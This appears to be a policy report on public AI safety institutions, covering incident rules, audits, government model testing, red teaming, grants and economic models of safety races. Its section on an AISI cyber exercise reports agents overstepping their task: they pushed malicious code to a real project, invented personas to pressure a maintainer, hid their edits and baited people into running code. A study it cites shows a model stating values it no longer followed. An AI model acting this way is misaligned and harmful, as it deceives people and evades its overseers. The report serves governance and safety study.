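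The Code is more exact about incidents than the American practices. Signatories have between two and fifteen days to report a serious incident, depending on the harm, and the shortest deadline applies to serious disruption of critical infrastructure. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, also sets deadlines by severity, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out, while New York's RAISE Act sets a single limit of 72 hours. A developer covered by all of these must classify incidents on at least two official scales, and can still use its own scale for voluntary reports to CAISI.

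The Code doesn't carry the presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would, and developers may rely on it to show that they comply only until such a standard exists. It covers the most capable models, but nothing comparable exists yet for the recruiters and banks that the high-risk rules address. The Code reached its users sooner partly because only a handful of companies train the most powerful models, and all of them employ people to write safety policies.

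### Who checks?

No one inspects companies on NIST's behalf. The agencies' October practices recommend that developers work with independent auditors, but all of the recommendations are voluntary. AISI has no power to inspect companies either. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the lack of independent verification of safety claims as one of ten gaps in Britain's arrangements.

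California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and describe how they build national and international standards, such as NIST's guidance, into it. It also forbids them, under threat of penalty, to make materially false statements about how they follow the framework, but it leaves open how anyone would detect such statements. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report on implementing the law, argues that California's choices at this stage will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

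Courts may do some of the checking after an accident. National Law Review expects the October practices to become a benchmark for whether a company designed and deployed its AI with reasonable care, even though the agencies state that the practices are not legal guidance. This is a forecast by lawyers who advise companies, and courts have had little time to test it. If it is right, a developer that ignores the practices would be taking a legal risk, and one that follows them would have a reason to document that before anything goes wrong.

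Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest a way for Britain to check companies in advance. AISI would help set the requirements for firms that test AI for critical national infrastructure, and the UK Accreditation Service, which already certifies laboratories and inspectors, would accredit the firms that meet them. Britain has long experience of accreditation in other fields, so this could work without a new regulator. But accreditation would verify only that the testers are competent, and they would still need definite standards to test against.

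The outside auditors whom leading American developers have promised to hire under their Joint Commitment with the White House face the same difficulty. An auditor could easily confirm that a company keeps a list of permitted network addresses, or that its logs can't be altered. But an auditor with only Manage 2.4 to go by would pass both the insurer that tolerates 12 errors and the one that tolerates 8, and might also pass one that tolerates 50.

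## What can only a government supply, and how dependable is the supply?

A public body has most to offer AI developers, even the richest, when a safety check requires classified information. An auditor can check a developer's logs without such information, but would need it to judge whether a model has given someone correct advice on building a nuclear weapon. Developers that need this information have hardly anywhere else to get it, yet the American and British institutes both ran into difficulties during 2026.

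### What companies cannot make for themselves

Governments collect intelligence on hostile states and terrorist groups, and hold weapons data that they don't release. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of tests that the US testing centre and the Department of Energy's laboratories run with classified datasets to measure chemical and biological risks. Companies can employ people with security clearances, but Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues judge in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that private firms struggle to do large-scale work with classified material and can't use the most sensitive material at all.

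A classified test also needs a secure site, because testers can't send secret questions to a developer's servers and prefer to bring the model to the questions. Government laboratories already have the buildings, networks and vetted staff. CSET wants agencies to share with companies what they have learned from running such sites, because American models are vulnerable to theft by the Chinese state and protection against such capable attackers could take years to develop. Companies can offer their own threat intelligence in return.

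The case for government is weaker for outside evaluation, since private organisations such as METR and Apollo Research also test models they didn't build. But a private evaluator may depend on AI companies' fees, and AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* points out that the companies can limit an evaluator's access or stop using it. A public institute doesn't need those fees, but it still needs the companies' permission to examine unreleased models, and the government it answers to may prefer a particular result.

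### Who should write which test?

Thurnherr and colleagues propose a two-step way to decide who should write a test. An institute can write it alone, write it jointly with experts it hires, pay outsiders to write it independently, or leave it to the AI companies, which might act voluntarily or under a mandate. The institute first works out which of these candidates are capable of writing the test, then which of those is most suitable.

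The ability to supply safety tools depends on expertise in the danger and in testing methods, security clearance, money, and access to the model. The amount of access needed varies a lot. Testers can write biology questions without seeing a particular model, but they usually need the model itself to develop a method for drawing out its hidden abilities. If the developer plans to publish the model's weights, testers need even more access, because attackers will be able to retrain it.

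Thurnherr and colleagues judge who is suited to develop a test by speed, independence, and whether a public body could detect a test that doesn't work. A company that benefits from a good score can still be a reasonable choice if outsiders can easily check its test.

| What the test measures | What it takes to write | Who should write it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, under attack by testers with access to its inner workings | Rare skills, possibly classified information, extensive access to the model | Government institutes, in-house |
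| Whether a model helps people towards biological weapons with unclassified information, measured in trials with human volunteers | Rare skills in biology, little special access | Several outside groups with public grants, and perhaps companies under a mandate |
| Whether a model helps with hacking, under attack by testers who see only what a user sees | Moderate skills, mostly unclassified information, little special access | Several outside groups with public grants, and perhaps companies under a mandate |

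Only one of these tests is assigned to government staff, although a failure in any of them could cause enormous harm. Nobody knows which routes to a biological weapon a model would make easier, so several groups looking in different places should find more of them than a single institute would. Secrecy also matters less than it might seem. Help with fixing a failed laboratory procedure is useful to a weapon-maker and to every biology student, and nobody needs a clearance to write a test of how well a model provides it.

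The criteria for choosing who writes a test can conflict. For an urgent danger, Thurnherr and colleagues want the quickest candidate to write it. With a new model, that will often be its developer, which also has the strongest interest in the result. They offer no rule for weighing speed against independence, and they acknowledge that the best choice of test writer will change as models do. For hacking, it has already changed. According to The National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026), a presidential order of June 2026 set up a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models, as part of a voluntary release framework.

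The memo's contributors included people at the British institute and Apollo Research, both of which would gain from more public spending on evaluation. They still worried about relying too heavily on institutes, which could become a "single point of failure" if governments cut their budgets. The failures in 2026 had causes other than budget cuts.

### A nuclear filter built from a government list

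xAI left nuclear weapons out of its tests of Grok 4 because of restrictions on nuclear information. Anthropic went to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the American nuclear stockpile and restricts much of that information. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how the two divided the work.

NNSA staff spent a year attacking Claude models in a secure environment. They then listed indicators that distinguish a conversation about making nuclear weapons from one about nuclear power, medicine or policy, and set the list's classification level low enough for Anthropic's staff to read it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories.

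Neither side could show the other everything it needed to check the result, because the NNSA had to protect its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its customers' conversations. Anthropic therefore generated artificial prompts, some worrying and some harmless, from examples that the NNSA supplied. It made more than 300 of them, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier, and the NNSA checked the labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the process.

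In this test the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the worrying prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, and 96.2 per cent of all its labels were correct. For all three figures to hold, nearly three-quarters of the prompts must have been worrying, which leaves about 80 harmless ones. That is too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless conversations would still have a more than 40 per cent chance of flagging none of the 80.

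A false alarm rate of 1 per cent would matter, because almost everyone who mentions nuclear weapons to a chatbot is harmless. Suppose 100,000 conversations touch on nuclear subjects and 20 of them are dangerous. The classifier would catch about 19 of the 20 but also flag about 1,000 harmless conversations, so a reviewer would read, on average, more than 50 flagged conversations to find each dangerous one.

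Anthropic ran into this problem when it used the classifier on a share of Claude's real traffic. News from the Middle East had prompted people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of these conversations. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, supplied enough context to clear them. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's own red team, who didn't know it was running. This is encouraging, but the red-teamers were using deliberately worrying prompts, and someone patiently trying to build a weapon would try to make their questions sound like a student's.

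The arrangement fits Thurnherr and colleagues' criteria well. Only the state could write the list, Anthropic was much better placed to build software around its own model, and the NNSA could check the result without reading any customer's messages. Anthropic offered to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily adopt the tool. The software may be easy to copy, but a small agency would have to repeat at least some of the year of secure testing and the NNSA's checking for every company that wanted its own version.

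### What the red teams found

Government red teams also attack the safeguards that developers put around their models. By late 2025 the British institute, AISI, had tested more than 30 systems, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that the institute found vulnerabilities in every one. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released.

AISI also found that, for certain kinds of malicious request, its experts needed about 40 times as much effort to get past one model's safeguards as they had needed for another model released six months earlier. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a release from AISI's parent department, DSIT, reports that the time to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours, and calls this a 40-fold improvement. AISI's own wording is narrower, since it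 compares two particular models and adds that protection varies from one model to another. Several hours of expert work is also not a great obstacle to a determined group.

Outsiders can learn much less about the repairs. The department says AISI works directly with developers to find and fix weaknesses before wide release, but it doesn't say how many were fixed. A developer might have repaired a particular hole, retrained the whole safeguard or judged the risk acceptable. The 40-fold difference doesn't show how much credit AISI deserves either, because developers were also working on their safeguards for their own reasons.

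The American centre's contribution is harder to see. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) reports that OpenAI's document on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on its Mythos and Fable models each list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI, as the American centre was then called. Funding and staffing may explain part of the difference. Transformer puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times. AP later gave the American centre's allocation as $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget. But the government may have classified some of CAISI's work, which companies might then leave out of public documents, and CAISI may have concentrated on what models can do rather than on their safeguards.

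### Agreements with five developers

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for testing before release and for research and testing afterwards. OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements with the centre from 2024, which they renegotiated to fit the Trump administration's priorities. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* concludes that every major American frontier developer now takes part, though Meta is not among the five.

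The agreements cover much that private evaluators can't easily get. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, and specialists from across the government can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased.

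Forty tests is a respectable number for a small office, and companies presumably wouldn't have kept sending models if they got nothing back. But CAISI didn't state how many of the tests led a developer to change anything. Reducing risk was also only one purpose. The agreements are meant to encourage voluntary product improvements and to inform the government about AI capabilities and the state of international competition.

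CAISI's position was weaker than the list of partners suggested. Congress had never given it permanent legal standing, and no law required companies or other agencies to act on its results. In April the White House had also forced out CAISI's director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. Burns had moved across the country and given up shares in Anthropic to take it.

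### An order to stop publishing

The announcement of the new agreements was removed from the centre's website within weeks. According to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a June 2026 Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, White House officials told CAISI to take it down while they finished the June order. After the president signed the order, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while the government put it into effect.

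The report relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter, some of whom saw the move as a contest between offices. Cairncross and his allies wanted security officials to have more say in testing, while others in the administration thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI sided with CAISI and called on the government to give the center more resources and responsibilities. A developer might well prefer a civilian laboratory it knows over a security agency that could delay a release.

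CAISI kept testing models internally, so the companies could still benefit. Everyone else lost something, including developers that use published results to check their own versions of a test. Security officials had some reason for caution, since a detailed account of how well a model hacks could help an attacker choose a model. But that concern doesn't apply to every result, and a short summary could leave out the dangerous details.

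The centre's halt on publishing its research on models outlasted the work on the testing framework that it was supposed to accompany. The administration finalised this voluntary framework in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In November, AP found that the centre, by then called CAISSI, had still not resumed publishing the research. It did help write the October practices on agents that exceed their instructions, so it could still publish general advice while withholding its research on particular models.

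Its independence was also in doubt. In October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI. AP later described the new reporting line as informal, citing two former officials. The centre had no permanent director by then, because Burns's successor had resigned after a few months.

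Some people argue that working closer to the president could bring CAISI influence and money, which it badly needs. Transformer's account of the summer partly supports them. CAISI seems to have tested one of Anthropic's most advanced models days before the government used export controls to block them, but the results apparently had little influence on the decision. Critics quoted by AP fear that officials could alter or soften findings to suit the technology industry. It is too early to tell which side is right. But a developer that cites a government test as an outside verdict will be less persuasive if the office that makes AI policy also supervises the testers.

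### Seventeen days without new models

Britain has no major AI developer, so its institute, AISI, depends on American companies and, as it discovered in September 2026, on the American government. On 1 September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners only, and AISI had not tested it. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, said in a letter to a parliamentary committee, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to the model. AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

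On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy with every new frontier model, because the companies were American.

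The White House then reversed its position. Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* relayed the news from The Telegraph on 11 October. The next day the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. According to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, Narayan had lobbied for the change and also credited a recent summit with King Charles where ministers and technology executives had talked.

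Cavanaugh and Camilleri's figure of 17 days matches the number of days between the two newspaper reports. The actual interruption may have been longer or shorter. AISI missed Mythos 5.1 more than three weeks before Politico's story, and The Indian Express notes that ministers never confirmed any wider loss of access.

Developers now release models so often that a 17-day gap can cover several launches. OpenAI and Anthropic launched three models between them on 22 September, two days before Politico's report. A test that arrives after release can still reveal a weakness, but by then customers and attackers have the model.

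The British government did not get much of a guarantee either. Asked how long the new arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The White House withdrew its request after lobbying, but it could make the request again.

Thurnherr and colleagues suggested that institutes in countries with frontier developers might run the most critical tests on behalf of the others. This would avoid duplicated work, and the American centre is the obvious candidate. But in autumn 2026, governments relying on it would have depended on an office that had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its findings.

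### Ten runs out of 122

AISI also interrupted its own supply. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in late July that went wrong. Staff ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. The models had access to the open internet, and AISI, as a trusted tester, had switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

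On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff found that an agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Within an hour of the alert, they had stopped every run and isolated the affected machines. But the agents had begun misbehaving on 25 July, so the misbehaviour went unnoticed for up to three days.

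AISI eventually counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 went beyond its task in about one run in five, compared with one in twelve across the whole exercise. These rates come from one unusual set-up and can't predict how the models behave elsewhere. Most of the actions also came from one long effort by a single agent.

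To solve the challenge, that agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the change. When somebody publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It sent people messages and files meant to get them, or their AI coding assistants, to run its code. One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts and files it had left behind.

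The maintainer refused the change. A member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm to anyone, but it accepts that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being careful.

The agents had no instructions for or against deceiving people. In some runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed. The AI Security Institute (AISI) can't be sure when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. It asked METR for an independent review, and in October it published a further study of why Mythos 5 had attempted the attack.

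The cause AISI had most control over was its failure to reassess the risk of internet access quickly enough as models improved. Its original assessment was based on earlier, weaker models. Private testers made comparable mistakes in the same month. Dey reports in *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks* that Claude models broke into outside systems because of errors in a third party's test environment. The AISI incident is therefore poor evidence that governments are worse than companies at testing models safely. It is better evidence that a tester with privileged access can cause the kind of harm it is looking for, since a member of the public couldn't have run Mythos 5 with its filters off.

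### Before the tests resumed

AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests and asked Britain's National Cyber Security Centre for help. AISI changed three of its practices before restarting the tests.

Previously, agents in these exercises had internet access by default. AISI planned network controls that let an agent reach only what it needs, as it already did in all its other evaluations, and staff now have to justify any internet access. It also added monitoring that can flag or block an action during a test. In July, only general security monitoring had caught the agent, and only after the event. Staff designing tests must now assume that a capable model may try to go beyond its task, limit in advance what it could do, and check that the task can be solved within the rules.

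The extra check on solvability is useful and takes little effort, and other testers could adopt it immediately. Live monitoring is harder because it has to recognise when an agent has done something it shouldn't, even though the agent's actions look like ordinary hacking practice. In the last week of September, AISI finished what it called the first phase of the work and could resume most of its testing.

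During the dispute over access, AISI spent nearly eleven weeks, from 28 July to 11 October, either holding back its riskiest hacking tests or reportedly waiting for the White House to let it see new American models. It still did other work, including its tests of GPT-6 Astra, but a developer counting on AISI to attack a new model's hacking safeguards under realistic conditions would have needed another tester.

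Anthropic had meanwhile stopped all outside hacking tests of its models after the July incidents. When it resumed them on 31 August, it required outside testers of models with reduced hacking safeguards to keep the models on isolated systems with no internet access by default, check those systems before starting, and monitor the models throughout. Dey's report mentions no exemption for governments. If the rules also cover AISI, then to test an Anthropic model under a real attacker's conditions, the public institute needs the company to agree to those conditions as well as to the test.

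## What does public funding for AI safety add?

A government can pay for safety research without a company's permission, which it would need to test an unreleased model. But it has to find work that nobody else would have paid for and choose a form of payment that gets it done.

A research grant pays people up front to study a question, so the funder bears the cost if the idea fails. Free computing power helps a team that has the idea and the staff but can't afford to train the models it wants to compare. A bounty pays only on delivery, which suits a funder that can describe exactly what it wants. AISI launched one in November 2024 for new tests of dangerous capabilities and for agent scaffolds. A subsidy or tax break makes a company's own safety work cheaper relative to its other spending. Trout cites two proposals for such tax incentives.

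### Sixty projects and £27 million

AISI's Alignment Project is only partly publicly funded. It started in July 2025 with just over £15 million. By February 2026 it had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The other partners include Canadian and Australian public bodies, charitable foundations, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. The announcement doesn't say how much each of them gave, so the taxpayer's share is unclear.

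The Alignment Project's £27 million fund is large for its field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy, the biggest charitable funder of such work, spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. The fund is worth about three times that, though some of its grants run for up to two years.

More than 800 applicants from 42 countries competed for the money, and about one in thirteen succeeded. Each sent a short proposal, which AISI judged on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team. The 101 shortlisted applicants then spent a few weeks improving their plans with an AISI researcher. A panel that excluded those researchers assessed the final versions.

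Company funders could have had some say in which projects were chosen. AISI's *How to apply* allows each funder to score applications by its own criteria. OpenAI stated that its contribution would not affect how projects are chosen, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*. AISI's rule would still let another company steer its share of the funding towards topics that suit it.

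The winners come from several disciplines. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, and two Stanford researchers are trying to make the results of training easier to predict. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building an AI system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Bengio is also one of the fund's expert advisers. AISI's procedures require assessors to consider conflicts of interest, but the overlap is awkward in a field with few senior people.

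Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million and cover all of a project's eligible costs, including salaries and computing. DIGIT reported that AWS offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits at the launch. Grantees can also get credits for using companies' models online. Researchers own what they produce, but the fund receives a free worldwide licence that it can pass on, so a developer could gain the right to use a method its inventors had patented.

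The fund can give frontier developers little direct subsidy. Under British subsidy rules, a business may be ineligible if it has received more than £315,000 in small public grants over three years, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). Some partners can finance companies on other terms, but AISI's own money goes mostly to universities and nonprofits.

In February AISI promised to open a second round in the summer. By August, AISI's *The Alignment Project* listed applications as closed and a similar programme as unlikely in 2026, although AISI expected to run other academic grants. A researcher who had spent the spring preparing an application would have had to find other funding.

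AISI's earlier Systemic Safety Grants were much smaller, totalling no more than £4 million across 20 projects. Unlike the Alignment Project, they address how banks, hospitals and transport networks can withstand failures of the AI they use, as AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience* explains. Model developers have less reason to pay for this work than for alignment, because it protects other organisations' systems and does little to improve the developers' own products.

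### From a supercomputer in Bristol to OpenAI

Britain's main public computing programme for AI gives researchers free time on supercomputers, including Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,448 Nvidia chips. For *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used Bristol's machines, with help from private supporters, to test whether training a model on a lot of text about misbehaving AI makes it behave worse.

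The researchers trained models from scratch on 500 billion tokens of text and varied only what the text said about AI. Each training run took about 20,000 hours of computing on one high-end chip. A run would occupy all of Isambard-AI for only about four hours, but a university would pay $40,000 for it at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. The main comparison needed at least three new runs.

Each test described a dilemma and offered one good and one bad action. An ordinary model chose the bad action 45 per cent of the time. When about 1 per cent of the training text consisted of invented documents about AI systems behaving well, the figure fell to 9 per cent. The improvement persisted after standard further training, but the method lowered scores on general ability tests by two to four points. Adding the documents only near the end of training worked almost as well, so the method would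 be cheap for a company to adopt.

OpenAI tried the method within about two months, in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026). It trained a model similar in size to o4-mini on 230,000 of the published documents and then trained it to reason. It trained a second version with documents about badly behaved AI and a third with neither set. On multiple-choice questions like those in the original study, the versions ranked as expected, though the gaps were smaller than in that study. On realistic tests of agents, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI concluded that the method had not meaningfully improved its model. However, the experiment used one set of documents and left out OpenAI's usual safety training, and the company wants to try variations of the method.

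Anthropic came closer to adopting the idea. In May 2026 it reported that Claude behaved better after training on stories about admirable AI systems and documents about Claude's constitution, the principles Anthropic has written for its models. The improvement appeared even in tests that looked nothing like the training material (*Teaching Claude why*). But several groups had published related methods by then, so Anthropic's success can't be credited to the computing time in Bristol.

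An Alignment Project grant then paid for a harder test. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) gave models an invented job, choosing which ship to send on a trading run. The models first read documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of seven rules, then practised on 8,192 examples in which the choice that followed the charter also made the most money. When the charter and profit later conflicted, models trained with the best-known set-up followed the charter 90 per cent of the time.

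The researchers then replaced 164 of the practice examples, or 2 per cent, with ones in which the dispatcher chose profit. The model now followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time. It still endorsed the charter in conversation, so a tester who only asked about its values would have missed the change. Baines and colleagues acknowledge that frontier companies may use the method differently, but the result is still a useful warning to a developer, whose real training data is bound to contain some examples that conflict with the behaviour it wants.

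No public record shows a frontier developer changing how it trains models because of a result the Alignment Project funded. This is weak evidence that the money has had no effect, because the first grants were barely a year old by late 2026 and companies reveal little about their training. The clearest documented path from public support to a developer started in Bristol and ended in a test that did not benefit OpenAI's model.

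### Who keeps a subsidy?

Part of a grant for an AI experiment goes to companies that rent out chips or sell access to models, at prices the funder doesn't set. The same can happen on a larger scale if a government subsidises businesses that use AI.

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents an economic model in which one company supplies an AI model and another, the deployer, adapts it for customers. The supplier sets a fee and chooses its openness, meaning how much documentation, code and other help it publishes. Openness makes the model easier to adapt, but also makes it easier for the deployer to switch to a rival's model later. The deployer also gains experience with the supplier's model, which gives it a reason to stay.

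Without a subsidy, a supplier may charge a low fee so that the deployer uses the model heavily and becomes attached to it. If the government pays part of the deployer's bill for each use, the deployer will use the model more at any given fee, so the supplier loses fewer sales by charging a high fee. In some conditions the supplier then abandons its low-fee strategy, raises the fee by more than the subsidy, and publishes less so that the deployer can't easily leave.

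In a hypothetical example, a deployer pays £10 for a batch of requests and the government offers £2 towards it. The deployer would pay £8 if the supplier kept its fee at £10, but pays £11 if the supplier raises the fee to £13. The supplier then collects £3 more, £2 from taxpayers and £1 from the deployer the subsidy was meant to help. The deployer adapts the model less as a result, and society is worse off even before counting the government's spending.

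This is only one of the outcomes. When the supplier would have charged a high fee anyway, a small subsidy can leave both companies, their rival and the customers better off. The model is also about AI use in general, not safety work. But a hospital that wants to test a chatbot on its own records needs much the same documentation and tools as one that wants to improve it, so a supplier that becomes less open could make both harder. A government can reduce this danger by paying for things that no single supplier sells, such as tests that run on any company's model.

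### When cheaper computing makes a race safer

Computing power differs from most subsidies because a company can use it to make its AI either safer or more capable. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that compete to build a dangerous technology and divide their spending between safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster, and performance, which helps them beat their rivals. For various settings, it computes the choices that no developer would want to change, given what the others are doing.

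When developers are alike, cheaper computing makes everyone safer if safety work grows faster with scale than performance work. If performance work grows faster, cheaper computing makes everyone less safe and more expensive computing makes everyone safer. This is roughly because a price cut lets every developer do more of both, and the extra performance can add more danger than the extra safety work removes. Which case describes real AI systems is uncertain and could change as methods improve.

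Subsidising a single developer can make a disaster more or less likely, depending on the size of the subsidy and who receives it. A large enough subsidy can make a disaster as unlikely as the government wants, presumably because a developer far ahead of its rivals can be careful without losing its lead. When one developer is more productive than the others, subsidising that one is often the safest choice. Subsidising one that takes safety much more seriously than its rivals usually reduces the risk too, but if it is only a little more careful than they are, the subsidy often makes a disaster more likely. A government would therefore have to measure how careful each company is, even though every company has a reason to exaggerate its own care.

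The model applies to cheap computing for companies that compete at the frontier, but much less to free computing for universities, which aren't racing to release products.

A later model suggests that safety spending alone may not do enough. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three developers in which the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent, a figure taken from a scenario rather than estimated. Raising every developer's safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing lowers the chance to 53.6 per cent, while a common limit on the pace of research lowers it to 4.1 per cent. The first result depends heavily on an assumption of diminishing returns, under which five times the computing produces safety knowledge only about 1.6 times as fast. If extra funding speeds up safety research more than that, a subsidy would achieve more.

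### Would the work have happened anyway?

AISI's Challenge Fund, which offers up to £200,000 for research on AI security, asks applicants for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding" (AISI's *Grants*). The Alignment Project similarly made applicants explain why they needed help and declare other funding. Such questions identify a few obvious cases of research that would happen anyway, but every applicant knows which answers funders want.

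Some of the scheme's terms may have favoured work that was already likely to happen. AISI recommended that projects it funded directly last four to six months, and it planned for them to start within two weeks of signing. One applicant objected that this left no time to hire anybody. AISI also normally pays monthly in arrears, so a grantee needs enough cash to begin. Teams that already have staff and money can meet these terms most easily, and they are also the most able to do the research without a grant.

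A better test would look at what rejected applicants went on to do. The Alignment Project shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60, leaving 41 without its funding. Suppose that two years later 14 of those 41 teams had done much the same work with other money. If the funded teams were similar, about 20 of their 60 projects would have gone ahead anyway. The fund would then have added about 40 projects at roughly £675,000 each, rather than 60 at £450,000.

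The winning proposals were probably somewhat better than the rejected ones, and better proposals find other backers more easily. AISI could deal with this by comparing only the proposals that scored just above and just below the funding cutoff, though that might leave only ten on each side. In a future round, it could instead choose among borderline proposals by lottery, which would make the comparison fair but might be hard to explain to a minister.

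Counting projects would still miss two effects. First, state funding can change what charities fund. A charity may move its money out of alignment, or it may fund the next-best proposal, in which case the field gains even if the winning project would have happened anyway. Second, a grant can change what people work on. The Yale and MIT economists would surely have done some research without the Alignment Project, but perhaps not on controlling AI. AISI could ask unsuccessful applicants from those disciplines what they worked on instead.

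## Can shared safety tools make AI riskier?

Some public help could make AI more dangerous, whereas a grant for work that would have happened anyway only wastes money. A developer may treat a better safety method as permission to release a more powerful model. A company may do less safety work because the law requires its customer to do more. People may trust a model because it passed a test that could never have caught the danger. Economists have built formal models of most of these effects but have very little data on AI companies to test them against.

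### Spending the gain on speed

If researchers found a cheap way to make many AI systems act according to human values and told every company and government how it works, the systems that companies deploy could still be just as risky a few years later. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains why with the safety-performance trade-off model, which Robert Trager, Allan Dafoe and three colleagues created. In this model, a developer with a given level of knowledge can build a safer system or a more capable one, and competition pushes it towards the more capable one.

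Jensen and colleagues, who include Trager, give a version with explicit equations:

- performance = B × (computing spent on performance)^β
- safety = A × (computing spent on safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

Safety is the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster, so a safety of 4 means a four in five chance of avoiding one. A and B measure how good the developer's methods are, and α and β measure how quickly extra computing improves its results. θ measures how much harder it gets to make a system safe as the system becomes more capable. Each developer's chance of winning the race is its share of everyone's total performance. Only the winner gets the prize, but a disaster hurts every developer.

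A better safety method raises A. Suppose a developer has a performance of 1 and a safety of 4, and θ is 1. If A doubles and nothing else changes, safety rises to 8 and the chance of disaster falls from 20 to 11 per cent. If the developer then doubles its performance, the chance returns to 20 per cent, and if it triples it instead, the chance is 27 per cent. If the computing spent on safety stays the same, a better method therefore makes a disaster more likely when performance^θ grows by a larger factor than A.

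Modeling Cooperation considers such a strong response "highly unlikely" in practice, because it requires a safety method that works equally well at every level of performance and a particular formula for who wins the race. More plausibly, competition can cancel some or all of the safety gain. Safety research may help most when developers care least about safety, because they are then already building the most capable systems they can afford. They have little room to respond, so better methods make everyone safer.

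A sudden change of behaviour can do more damage than a gradual one. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models two rival states racing to use a new technology. Each can deploy its newest version, deploy an older version it understands better, or wait and learn more. In one example, losing the race is 30 per cent as bad as a disaster, and each use of the older version carries a 5 per cent risk of disaster.

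Under those settings, when the two states are level and each use of the newest version has a 22 per cent risk of disaster, each state is content with the older version as long as the other is too. The race then has about a 9 per cent chance of ending in disaster. If safety research cuts the 22 per cent risk to 20, each state gains by switching to the newest version even if its rival doesn't. Both switch, and the chance of disaster rises to about 21 per cent. Researchers would have to cut the newest version's risk to about 8 per cent to make the race as safe as it was before the improvement.

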